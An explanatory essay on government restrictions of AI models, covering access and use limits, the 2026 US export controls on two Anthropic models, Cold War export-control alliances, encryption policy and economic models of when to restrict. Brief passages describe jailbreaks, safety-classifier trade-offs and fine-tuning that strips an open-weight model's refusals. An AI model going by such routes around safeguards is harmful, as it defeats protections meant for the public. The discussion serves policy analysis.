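# When and how governments should restrict the use of AI models, and how allies coordinate

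## What a government can restrict, and whom it must order

Governments can limit who may use an artificial intelligence model, what people may use it for, and how soon it goes on sale. The hardest disputes concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at the time or those close to them, because the same skill often serves both defence and attack. A model that can find security flaws in a hospital's software for the hospital can also find them for a thief. In June 2026 the United States placed export controls on two frontier models, which meant that sending them to foreign countries or persons required a government licence. Their developer, Anthropic, responded by shutting both down worldwide. The government lifted the last of the controls after 18 days.

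A use restriction bans or sets conditions on a particular use of a model, whoever the user is. One example is the European Union's ban on AI tools that make fake nude pictures of real people. An access restriction limits who may use the model, whatever they want it for, for example by letting only approved organisations log in. Enforcing a use restriction requires knowing what people are asking the model for, while enforcing an access restriction requires knowing who they are.

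### The path of a request

A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that the developer produces by training. Most people never have a copy of the file and instead send their questions to a computer that does. A model offered this way is called a hosted model.

For example, a nurse might type a question into an app that her hospital bought from a small software company, which did not train the model itself. The app adds instructions to her question and sends both to a data centre, which may belong to the model's developer or to a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A server there checks which account sent the request and whether that account has used up its quota. A safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests and answers it rates as dangerous, screens the question. The model then writes its answer, which a classifier may also screen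 as it is being written. The answer goes back to the nurse through the app.

A government can act on any of the four parties along that route: the developer, the cloud host, the business that builds on the model, and the user. The developer controls the most. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and listed twenty ways to monitor, verify or limit what a hosted model does. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. These companies identify account holders, keep logs, filter answers, confine processing to chosen regions, cap the number of requests and cut off customers who break the rules. In May 2026 Anthropic's first customer tier allowed 50 requests a minute and its fourth allowed 4,000. So a government that wanted tighter limits would mostly be asking firms to change settings they already use for billing and abuse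 control.

The ratings are largely one person's reading of vendor documents, though a second rater checked seven of the twenty. Ansari says the ratings hold only when the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium skill. None of the twenty is rated adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

Governments can also act through cloud hosts. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues for this on the grounds that few organisations can develop a frontier model, they all need enormous computing power, and the companies that rent it out can see how much each customer uses. Hosts also sell other firms' models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), customers could reach Fable 5, one of the two models in the June case, through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as from Anthropic directly. An order that did not cover the hosts would leave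 the model available through them.

The software company between the developer and the hospital knows things that nobody upstream does. The developer, for example, may see a hospital's entire staff as one account. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of their users. EU law already gives these parties separate names and duties. *Article 3* of the AI Act, as the European Commission publishes it, calls the developer a "provider", the software company a "downstream provider" and the hospital a "deployer". A person who uses the system for personal purposes outside work is not a deployer.

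Last, governments can prosecute users who break the law. *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directs the US Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to illegally access or damage a computer. Prosecution does not burden lawful users, but it begins only after the offence, and the prosecutor has to find the culprit somewhere the law can reach.

The US government can give an American developer orders that cover its customers worldwide. When the developer is based in another country, a government can close its own market to the model, but it has no comparable power to keep the model available to its citizens once the developer's home government wants it shut off.

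### Restrictions from mild to severe

Bans on particular uses are the mildest restrictions. The EU's first set has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers what the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes in *Prohibited practices* as manipulative, exploitative and social control or surveillance practices. The newest ban, on fake nudes and child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers selling such a system, putting it into service and using it, according to the wording quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reported that the provisional deal of May also covered sellers whose systems lack reasonable safeguards against such pictures, so a use ban can also impose a duty on developers. Companies risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover,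 according to The Brussels Times's *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

A use ban takes almost nothing from people who have no wish to do the banned thing. Its main weakness is enforcement. On the first day of the EU's ban on sexualized deepfakes, nine of the ten most popular "undressing" sites in the EU still worked, according to a count by the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation that UA.News relayed from Politico in *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed their regulators. One day is too short to judge a law, but the older bans have a longer record. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, found that a year after those bans took effect, no authority had announced an enforcement action, though authorities had held the power to enforce for only about half of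 that year. Undoing a use ban takes new legislation, which is slow, but nobody has to rebuild anything.

Conditions on the service come next: the filters, identity checks, logs, regional limits and request caps on Ansari's list. They stop careless and moderately skilled misuse and slow down more skilled misuse. Lawful users have some requests refused and lose some privacy, since somebody keeps a record of what they ask. The developer can loosen a cap or filter quickly, but retraining a classifier takes some weeks.

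Restricting access to vetted users is a bigger step, because everyone else loses the capability, however innocent their purpose. Anthropic had done this voluntarily before any government order. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but the public got Fable 5, with heavy safeguards, while a small group of partners got Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. The US Commerce Department also used a list when it relaxed its June order. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes the letter, which lifted the licence requirement for named entities, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lists are easy to extend, but someone has to decide on each name. They also do not protect against dishonest insiders or stolen passwords.

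In a pre-release review, a government, or someone acting for it, tests a model before the developer releases it. The review can find a dangerous ability before anyone outside the developer depends on the model, but it delays release. Under Executive Order 14409, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a "covered frontier model", one whose cyber capability passes a classified threshold, for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. If a review ends without objection, little has to be reversed, but testers can miss abilities that they don't think to test for or don't have time to test.

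Under licensing, a developer must wait for government approval, whereas under voluntary review it can go ahead if it hears nothing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a version in which only developers who submit to oversight may train potentially risky frontier models, and the government enforces this by making access to very large amounts of computing power conditional on compliance. Such a regime could stop a model from ever existing, which no other restriction can. The loss to lawful users is hard to measure because they never see the model they would have used. The government can easily grant a refused licence later, but it can't undo the months of delay. The American order explicitly withholds any authority for a mandatory licence of this kind. Whether a regime should select models by the computing power used to train them or by what they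 can do in tests is a separate and much-debated question.

Suspending a released model is the most drastic restriction. It immediately ends all lawful and criminal use of a hosted model, and it breaks the products that other businesses have built on it. *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, lets the Commission request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider, and if the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding instead of requesting a restriction.

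The steps on this ladder can overlap in practice. The June order formally restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. A government can get a narrow restriction only if the systems needed to carry it out already exist.

### Hosted models and open weights

Suspension works on a hosted model because the developer can switch the model off. The weights sit on servers that the developer controls or rents, and, as Reddie puts it, access to a capability crosses the border rather than possession of the technology. If the developer stops answering requests, every customer loses the capability. The developer can restore it by answering requests again. Anthropic announced the end of the export controls on 30 June and reopened Fable 5 the next day.

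The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model file. Anyone can download it, copy it and run it on their own machine, so a recall would require every holder, including unknown ones, to delete every copy. Reddie notes that this is why US licensing rules have so far not covered published open weights. Governments also lose most other controls, because there is no account to check and no central log, and a user who runs the file at home can leave out the classifier. A modest amount of further training (fine-tuning) can remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model, which is why Ansari treats fine-tuners as a separate class of adversary.

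Some control remains after an open-weight model is released. A cloud company can refuse to run it for customers, and a ban on a harmful use applies whatever software people have. But only restrictions imposed before release, namely review and licensing, can keep the model's capabilities out of the wrong hands. Keeping the weights private doesn't guarantee control either, since thieves can steal them. For users, the great merit of open weights may be that no government can take the model away.

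### Jailbreaks and safety classifiers

A jailbreak is a technique, usually a way of wording or disguising a request, that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor one gets an answer to something the safeguards blocked only out of caution, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. The categories are useful, but Anthropic also sells the model, so it has an interest in how each case is classified. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully proof against jailbreaks, and Reddie similarly thinks that rules demanding perfection may be incompatible with having useful frontier models.

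Safety classifiers are among the main defences, but they also block some harmless requests. In simplified terms, a classifier scores each exchange by how dangerous it looks and blocks everything above a cut-off. No cut-off separates all dangerous requests from all harmless ones, because the two can look the same. For example, a program's owner and an attacker may ask about the program's weak points in the same words. Lowering the cut-off therefore stops more attackers but also blocks more owners.

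Developers first decide how many wrongly blocked requests they can tolerate. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) chose the cut-offs that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms under fixed ceilings. One ceiling allowed the false-alarm rate on longer conversations to rise by at most half a percentage point. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the resulting system refused about 19 more (0.38%).

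Because dangerous requests are rare, even a false-alarm rate of 0.38% can mean that most blocked requests are harmless. If, for illustration, ten in a million requests were dangerous and the classifier caught all ten, it would also block about 3,800 harmless ones.

Better classifiers ease the trade-off. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic cut the rate on live traffic to 0.05%, or about 500 in a million. Their system gave stronger protection than their earlier design and used a fortieth of the computation. However, it guarded against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where harmless questions that look dangerous may well be rarer than in everyday programming.

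When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it instead chose to accept many false alarms, blocking nearly all biology questions and passing them to a weaker model. Anthropic estimated that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months, so the strict classifier gave other users earlier access while biologists had to rely on the weaker model for most of their work. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that by August a retrained classifier had reduced these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, which still ruled the model out for professional drug research.

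### Three disputed questions

Three disputes recur in the history of these powers. The oldest is whether to act before or after anyone has proved harm. Waiting is less risky when a model is hosted, because a government can still have it withdrawn, and riskier when its weights are open. The second is what finding or event should lead a government to impose or tighten a limit. The discovery of a jailbreak is a poor trigger on its own, since someone will nearly always find one. The third is whom to act with, because a limit in one country achieves little if an ally sells the same capability, while a limit imposed by the developer's home country can cut off allies who had no say in it. The United States and its allies have argued over this third question since 1949, first about machine tools and later about computers.

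## How allies controlled arms technology and encryption, 1949–2000

For most of the Cold War, the allies negotiated export controls in Paris at the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), where they agreed on what their companies could not freely sell to the Soviet Union and other communist countries. The United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg began the work on 1 January 1950, and West Germany, Japan and several others had joined by 1953. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and the US Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, doubted that the members had ever put their agreement in writing.

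### CoCom's lists and vetoes

Members kept three common lists, covering munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. They argued mostly about the industrial list, because it covered dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses), such as jet engines and computers. By one estimate, the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by July 1958.

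A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item needed an exception, which its government requested at a weekly meeting of the members. A request passed if no member objected, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991). Any member could therefore veto a request, but in practice the United States did nearly all the vetoing. In 1977 the members considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31, and the United States had objected to 30 of those. None of the rejected requests was American, although American companies had made 419 of the 1,087.

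The low refusal rate probably understates the veto's effect, since companies had little reason to request what they expected Washington to block. The United States took far longer to review requests than the rules allowed. Some foreign officials suspected it of delaying their companies' requests to help American companies, while others blamed its bureaucracy. According to the National Academies, the United States persuaded its partners to allow no exceptions after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

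Each member enforced CoCom's decisions under its own laws by licensing exports, checking shipments and prosecuting offenders. CoCom could not punish a government that ignored a decision. A government could also declare that its national interest required a sale and go ahead despite an objection. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that governments did so only about 12 times in 30 years, but they more often avoided submitting awkward cases to the committee.

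Early on, American money helped hold the group together. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's entire trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. Under the Battle Act of 1951, the United States threatened to end aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to the communist bloc, but it never did so. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with the East was worth more than the aid, yet the members stayed. West German officials still thought the committee necessary in 1979, and Japan could cite the embargo lists when it wanted to refuse a Soviet or Chinese request without giving offence.

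### Diverted customers and the two-ally game

When one ally refuses a sale, the customer may buy from another. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes how this happened to Cyril Bath, an American company that applied in 1976 to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. The US government refused, then changed its mind because the Soviets could get such presses from France. CoCom still blocked the American sale, on the grounds that France had never admitted to making its own. Cyril Bath lost the order even though the Soviets had the French presses. In 1978 President Carter refused to let Sperry-Univac sell a computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency. He reversed the decision in 1979, but a French company got the contract.

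A simple game shows when allies can solve this problem by reassuring each other. Suppose two allies, A and B, each have a supplier of the same technology. An ally that restricts sales loses 2. Each ally gains 6 in security, but only if both restrict, because if only one does, users can switch to the other's supplier. If both restrict, each ends up with 4. If only one restricts, it loses 2 and the other gains *g* from the customers who switch. In each cell below, A's result comes first.

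| | B restricts | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A restricts** | 4, 4 | −2, *g* |
| **A stays out** | *g*, −2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose *g* is 1. An ally that expects its partner to restrict should restrict too, because 4 is better than 1. An ally that expects its partner to stay out should also stay out, because 0 is better than −2. Cooperation is stable once it starts, so each ally needs only assurance that the other will restrict.

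If *g* is 5, an ally does better by staying out whatever its partner does, so promises alone no longer work. Somebody has to impose a penalty of more than 1 on an ally that undercuts its partner, or pay more than 1 to an ally that restricts alongside its partner. The threshold is *g* = 4, where an ally does equally well by joining its partner or undercutting it.

Even below that threshold, an ally that would gain more from diverted customers needs more confidence that its partner will restrict. If it thinks its partner will restrict with probability *p*, restricting is worth 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average, or 6*p* − 2, while staying out is worth *gp*. Restricting is better only if *p* is greater than 2/(6 − *g*). When *g* is 0, the ally must think its partner is more than one-third likely to restrict. When *g* is 3, the required probability rises to more than two-thirds.

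Through CoCom, members knew what the others had promised, and the veto stopped a member that followed the rules from selling to a customer that another member had turned away, which brought *g* close to zero. American aid served as a side payment, and the threat to end it served as a penalty. Real allies also deal with each other repeatedly, so a country that cheats may lose its partners' help later.

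The example leaves out suppliers in third countries. If they sell the same technology, users can switch to them, and the gain of 6 shrinks or disappears even when both allies restrict. Sweden and Switzerland never joined CoCom and made some of the products on its lists, though both cooperated with it informally.

For AI models, *g* depends on whether both allies have developers of similar quality and how easily customers can switch between them. A business that uses models through a cloud company can often change supplier much faster than a factory can replace a machine, so *g* could be large. If only one ally has a frontier developer, the other has few customers to gain and mainly worries about losing its own access.

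### Toshiba–Kongsberg

Even with a veto, CoCom depended on each government to catch companies that lied. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union wanted machines that could cut quieter propellers for its submarines. Its trade agency Tekmashimport found two willing suppliers: Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, and Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker. In 1981 they agreed to provide four milling machines, worth $17.4 million, with Norwegian computers and software to control them.

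CoCom's rules barred the export of machine tools that could move along three or more independent axes, and the ones Toshiba Machine sold to the Soviet Union had nine. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), the company told Japan's trade ministry that the machines had two axes and would go to a civilian plant in Leningrad. Kongsberg, which supplied equipment for them, told the Norwegian authorities that the equipment was for simpler machines. Both governments approved the exports. Each machine stood two storeys high and weighed over 220 tonnes, but no Japanese official noticed that Toshiba Machine had shipped a different model from the one on the licence. The company then sold the Soviets four more machines, this time with five axes. Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* reported that its president had told his export manager to "do what had to be done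 to get the business".

Japan had only 34 inspectors for CoCom rules and Norway only six licensing officials, according to press reports that Wrubel cites, compared with 488 in the US Commerce Department's export licensing office. The comparison somewhat overstates the US advantage, because American officials had more to license, including foreign companies' resales of American goods. Still, a larger staff in Japan or Norway could at least have looked at the machines.

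The United States then had to persuade Japan that a violation had occurred. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA analyst's personal account, dates the first American complaint to early or mid-1986. Japan denied the allegations, then rejected a second complaint that December, relying on information from Toshiba. Norway began a serious investigation in early 1987, but Japan started one only after American newspapers took up the story in April. It admitted the violation between May and July. The intelligence convinced analysts, but some officials wanted evidence that would stand up in court. Allies who share secret findings about AI models could easily have the same disagreement.

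Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, too wide a range to help judge how much enforcement would have been worth paying for. Japan punished Toshiba Machine by banning it from trading with communist countries for a year, and raised the maximum prison sentence for export violations from three years to five. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. The US Congress added its own sanctions in August 1988, though the Reagan administration had argued that punishing allied companies would make their governments less willing to cooperate.

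Companies outside Japan and Norway were also to blame. Norwegian investigators found that French, British, Italian and West German companies had sold the Soviets 140 milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. CoCom began working on a common enforcement standard in January 1988, and in June 1990 its members promised to meet it by April 1991.

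A customer can deceive an AI developer, for example by giving a false name or location, just as an applicant can deceive a licensing officer. If the developer hosts the model, it can close the account when it discovers the lie. It can't do this with stolen model weights, which are more like the milling machines that nobody could get back from Leningrad.

### Wassenaar and the loss of the veto

The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and in November 1993 CoCom's members agreed to disband it. From January 1994 each country decided for itself what to license, and no member could block another's sales (Grimmett, 2006, *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls*). CoCom closed in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia.

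Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still keep common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, but its founding text, the *Initial Elements* (1996), allows one member to sell what another has refused to sell, a practice called undercutting. A member must notify the others if it approves a sale of an item on the sensitive list that is essentially identical to one another member refused in the previous three years. It has 60 days after the approval to do so, and the customer may already have the goods by then.

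In the two-ally game, such notices can give each government some assurance about what its partners are doing. They impose no penalty, so they help mainly when *g* is small. The United States tried to ban undercutting in December 1999, but Russian and Ukrainian delegates reportedly blocked the proposal. Members could no longer veto one another's exports, but they could still block changes to the rules because Wassenaar's decisions require consensus.

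Members did not always meet the weaker duties either. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2002), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that about half of Wassenaar's members had failed to report refusals on time. Some members of Wassenaar and three similar groups took as long as a year to put agreed list changes into national law. Wassenaar members also controlled high-performance computers differently. Still, State Department officials credited Wassenaar with an agreement on shoulder-fired missiles, and a former head of its secretariat thought things would have been worse without it.

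A year's delay matters more for AI models because developers often replace them within months. Wassenaar's record is less useful for judging what a small group of close allies could do, since its problems came partly from having many members with different enemies. The United States later negotiated controls on chip-making equipment directly with Japan and the Netherlands.

### The encryption dispute of the 1990s

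Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. If the method has no flaws, an attacker has to try one key after another. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

The US government classed strong encryption as a munition because it wanted to keep reading foreign messages. In 1992 it agreed to quickly approve mass-market software for export if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. American companies then made strong versions of their products for the US market and weak ones for export. Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys in the United States and 40-bit keys abroad. The export edition of Lotus Notes, an office program, used 64-bit keys but gave the US National Security Agency 24 of the bits, which left the agency only 40 to guess.

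Others could also break 40-bit encryption. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message from Netscape's export version in eight days. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, broke another 40-bit key in three and a half hours. By then the Clinton administration had moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's controls. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. Foreign customers had reason not to want products that gave the authorities this access. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

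Foreign companies sold strong encryption that US controls kept American companies from exporting. Brokat, a German firm, offered banks software that added 128-bit protection to American browsers with weak encryption. RSA Data Security, an American firm, opened an Australian subsidiary to develop strong encryption outside US controls. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries other than the United States.

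The US government tried to persuade its allies to adopt similar controls. In December 1998 Wassenaar's members agreed to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits, but each country still made its own licensing decisions. In June 1999 the German government announced that it would not restrict encryption at home and wanted to strengthen German suppliers. The controls diverted customers to foreign suppliers, but even perfect agreement among the allies would have added little security, because so many people could write strong encryption or download it for free. In the two-ally game, the gain of 6 was disappearing. The controls probably gave the intelligence agencies some extra years of readable communications, because most people use whatever protection comes with their software.

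American programmers also challenged the controls in court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. He argued that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech, and that the government could not require a licence to publish it. A district judge agreed, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the decision by two votes to one. The court withdrew that opinion in September to rehear the case. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were lawful. These rulings put pressure on the government, but none finally struck down the controls.

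The government gave way first, announcing in September 1999 that it would abandon key-length limits for most products. Under rules issued in January 2000, companies could export retail encryption of any strength after a single technical review, except to a few countries such as Iran and North Korea. Anyone could post open source code online after notifying the government. The old limits still weakened security in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using export-grade keys, a flaw they named FREAK.

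*AI has granted America vast new powers*, an Economist article carried by The Straits Times, compares AI models with encryption, nuclear weapons and fighter jets. It argues that control depends on the nature of the technology and on whether rivals can develop it themselves. By that test, frontier models should be easier to control than encryption was. One good programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, while training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, and its developer can keep the weights secret. Open-weight models are more like encryption. As they improve, restricting hosted models achieves less, though the experience with encryption in the 1990s doesn't show how quickly open-weight models will catch up.

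The article also suggests that America might keep the best models, offer allies the next best and sell a weakened version to everyone else. The export browsers were an early example of that policy, and their users got worse protection against criminals as well as American spies. With AI, an ally with the older model might miss a software flaw that an attacker's newer model finds.

The court cases are less help with AI models because Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish code that people could read, and nobody can read model weights as they would a program. A developer could still try to argue that publishing weights is free speech. It is unclear whether customers of a hosted model receive an export at all.

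## Theories of acting early or late, 1974–2025

Governments usually have to decide whether to restrict a new technology before they know how much harm it will do. Economists and philosophers have argued for decades about what to do in the meantime. Much of the argument depends on whether people can undo the technology's release and how they find out that it is dangerous.

### Irreversible choices and late knowledge

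Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a society that must decide whether to develop a wilderness, for example by flooding a valley for a dam, before it knows how much people will value the wilderness later. If it preserves the valley now, it can still build the dam in ten years, but once it builds the dam, it can't get the valley back. Preserving the valley therefore has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value, because it lets people act on what they learn later. This holds even for a decision-maker who is not averse to risk. The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year.

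For AI models, the argument favours restricting an open-weight model first and relaxing the restriction later, because a government can usually lift a restriction but nobody can recall published model weights. But restrictions can also do lasting damage. Patients can die waiting for a drug that researchers would have found with a restricted model. American limits on encryption kept weakening security long after the government lifted them.

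David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee which changes it needs. By the time they can see the harm, the economy has grown around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In Collingridge's example, an early British royal commission on motoring thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

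Collingridge thought that people would always make mistakes about technology, so they should prefer choices that let them discover mistakes quickly and correct them easily. He did not conclude that governments should ban new technologies until they understand them. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock apply a similar idea to AI. They argue that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should want governments to keep as many options open as they can, because technology often changes faster than law.

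Collingridge's problem also applies to hosted models, even though a developer can switch one off in minutes. Withdrawing a model can be easy in the first week after release, but two years later hospitals and banks may have rebuilt their work around it, and switching it off may do more harm than leaving it on.

### The precautionary principle and Sunstein's objection

The precautionary principle is the best-known argument for acting early. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions of the principle require whoever wants to introduce a technology to prove that it is safe.

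The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacked the strong version of the precautionary principle, most fully in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that it gives no guidance, because there are risks on every side. A government that approves drugs slowly protects people from dangerous drugs but lets others die for lack of good ones. If the principle forbids any action that might cause serious harm, it forbids both fast and slow approval. Sunstein thought people find the principle useful only because they notice some risks and overlook others, such as the risk of missing out on benefits they have never had.

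The objection applies directly to models that find software flaws. Releasing one may help thieves break into a hospital's computers, but withholding it may leave flaws unfixed that thieves could find another way. A government can't choose between these risks just by deciding to be cautious.

The objection is much weaker against the Rio version, which only rules out one bad argument for delay. Sunstein himself accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes. It says governments should sometimes take precautions against a terrible outcome even if they can't put a probability on it, as long as they also consider the downsides of those precautions. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how likely the catastrophe is and how large those downsides are.

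### A two-period example

Suppose a government must decide in each of two periods whether to restrict an AI model that is hazardous with probability *p*. Restriction loses benefits worth 4 per period. Unrestricted use causes harm worth 100 per period if the model is hazardous and none if it is safe (these numbers are invented). After the first period, everyone learns whether the model is hazardous. Losses in both periods count equally.

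If the government restricts the model now, it loses 4. It loses another 4 in period two if the model turns out to be hazardous, so the expected total loss is 4 + 4*p*. If it releases the model now, its expected loss in period one is 100*p*. It would then restrict the model if it proved hazardous, which adds the same 4*p*. Restricting now is better if 4 + 4*p* is less than 104*p*, which means that *p* must exceed 4/100, or 4%.

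Now suppose nobody can undo the release. A hazardous model then does damage in both periods, so the expected loss from release is 200*p*. The expected loss from restricting first is still 4 + 4*p*. Restricting first is better if *p* is above 4/196, so the threshold falls to about 2%.

This lower threshold comes from the effect that Arrow and Fisher described. Suppose *p* is 3%. Releasing the model costs 6 on average, and restricting it until the truth is known costs 4.12. A government that ignored the fact that it would learn the truth would expect a cost of 7 if it restricted now and released later, or 8 if it restricted twice, so it would release the model at once. Learning cuts the expected cost of waiting from 7 to 4.12, so the quasi-option value is 2.88.

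Finally, suppose the government can undo the release, but people learn whether the model is hazardous only by using it. A government that restricts the model in period one learns nothing and faces the same decision in period two. Restricting in both periods brings a loss of 8. Releasing the model in period one brings an expected loss of 100*p*, plus 4*p* for restricting it in period two if it proves hazardous. Restricting in both periods is better if 8 is less than 104*p*, so the threshold rises to 8/104, or about 7.7%. Restricting first and releasing later brings an expected loss of 4 + 100*p*, which is never less than the loss from releasing at once.

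If people can learn whether the hazard is real only by using the model, and can't undo its release, they find out too late to act on it. The expected loss from releasing the model is 200*p*, the loss from restricting it twice is 8, and the threshold is again 4%. The table shows how likely the hazard must be before restriction is the better choice.

| | People learn with time | People learn only through use |
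|---|---|---|
| **Release can be undone** | 4% | 7.7% |
| **Release cannot be undone** | 2% | 4% |

With these costs, someone who thinks the probability *p* is 1% should release the model in all four cases, and someone who thinks it is 20% should restrict it in all four. The theories of learning and irreversibility change the decision only for people whose estimates fall roughly between 2% and 8%. Many public arguments about whether to wait are probably about *p*, or about the ratio of 4 to 100.

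### Slow adoption when time reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built a more detailed model. Its economy has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one such as generative AI. The new technology improves faster but may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. After a disaster, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. The damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become, because a more capable system can do more harm when misused.

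Society starts with a belief μ that there will be a disaster. Each year without one makes people more optimistic, at the rate

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ),

where λ is how quickly a disaster tends to arrive if there is going to be one. In their numerical example the belief starts at 20% and a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. If nothing happens, the belief falls to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40.

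A sector should switch when its gain from the new technology this year exceeds the loss it risks this year. In the numerical example the rule simplifies to

*N* − *O* > μλη × [*O*/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (*D* − 1)*N*/(ρ − *g*ₙ)].

Here *N* and *O* are the sector's output with the new and old technology, *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are their growth rates, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. *D* is the damage as a multiple of new-technology output, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The left side is the gain. The term μλη on the right is the chance per year that the disaster arrives and the sector can't switch back, and the bracket is the sector's total present and future loss if that happens.

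In a model by Acemoglu and Lensman, the sectors with the least potential for damage should switch to the new technology first, and the others should follow as people become more confident. Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that damage would range from one to five times a sector's output and that half the sectors would be unable to switch back if it occurred. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows at 3.8%, it should take almost 60. Faster progress should slow adoption because the possible damage also grows faster, while a short delay gives up little compared with the much larger benefits that come later.

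These figures are not forecasts. In both cases the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so switching at the beginning gains nothing. The results also depend heavily on the gap between the 4% discount rate and the growth rate. A permanent loss that starts at 1 a year and grows with the technology has a present value of about 71 when growth is 2.6%, but 500 when growth is 3.8%. A slightly higher discount rate would greatly reduce the second figure.

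The paper's argument about companies needs fewer of these assumptions. Companies that bear only part of the damage switch too early, and may switch in the wrong order. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-made disinformation that greatly harms everyone else. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve on the free market with a use restriction that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

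They also assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed regardless of how many sectors have switched. They think this is reasonable because people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. But they acknowledge that early adoption could help people learn or could increase the risk, and they leave both possibilities to later work.

### Faster adoption when use reveals the danger

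*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changed that assumption. Its model has two periods. Each unit of AI use brings a benefit *b* and, if AI is harmful, damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. If AI is harmful, the chance that people discover this in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it, so they discover nothing if no one uses it.

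If a government can reverse adoption and counts both periods equally, full adoption is best whenever the probability of harm is below

2*b*/(*d* + *b*).

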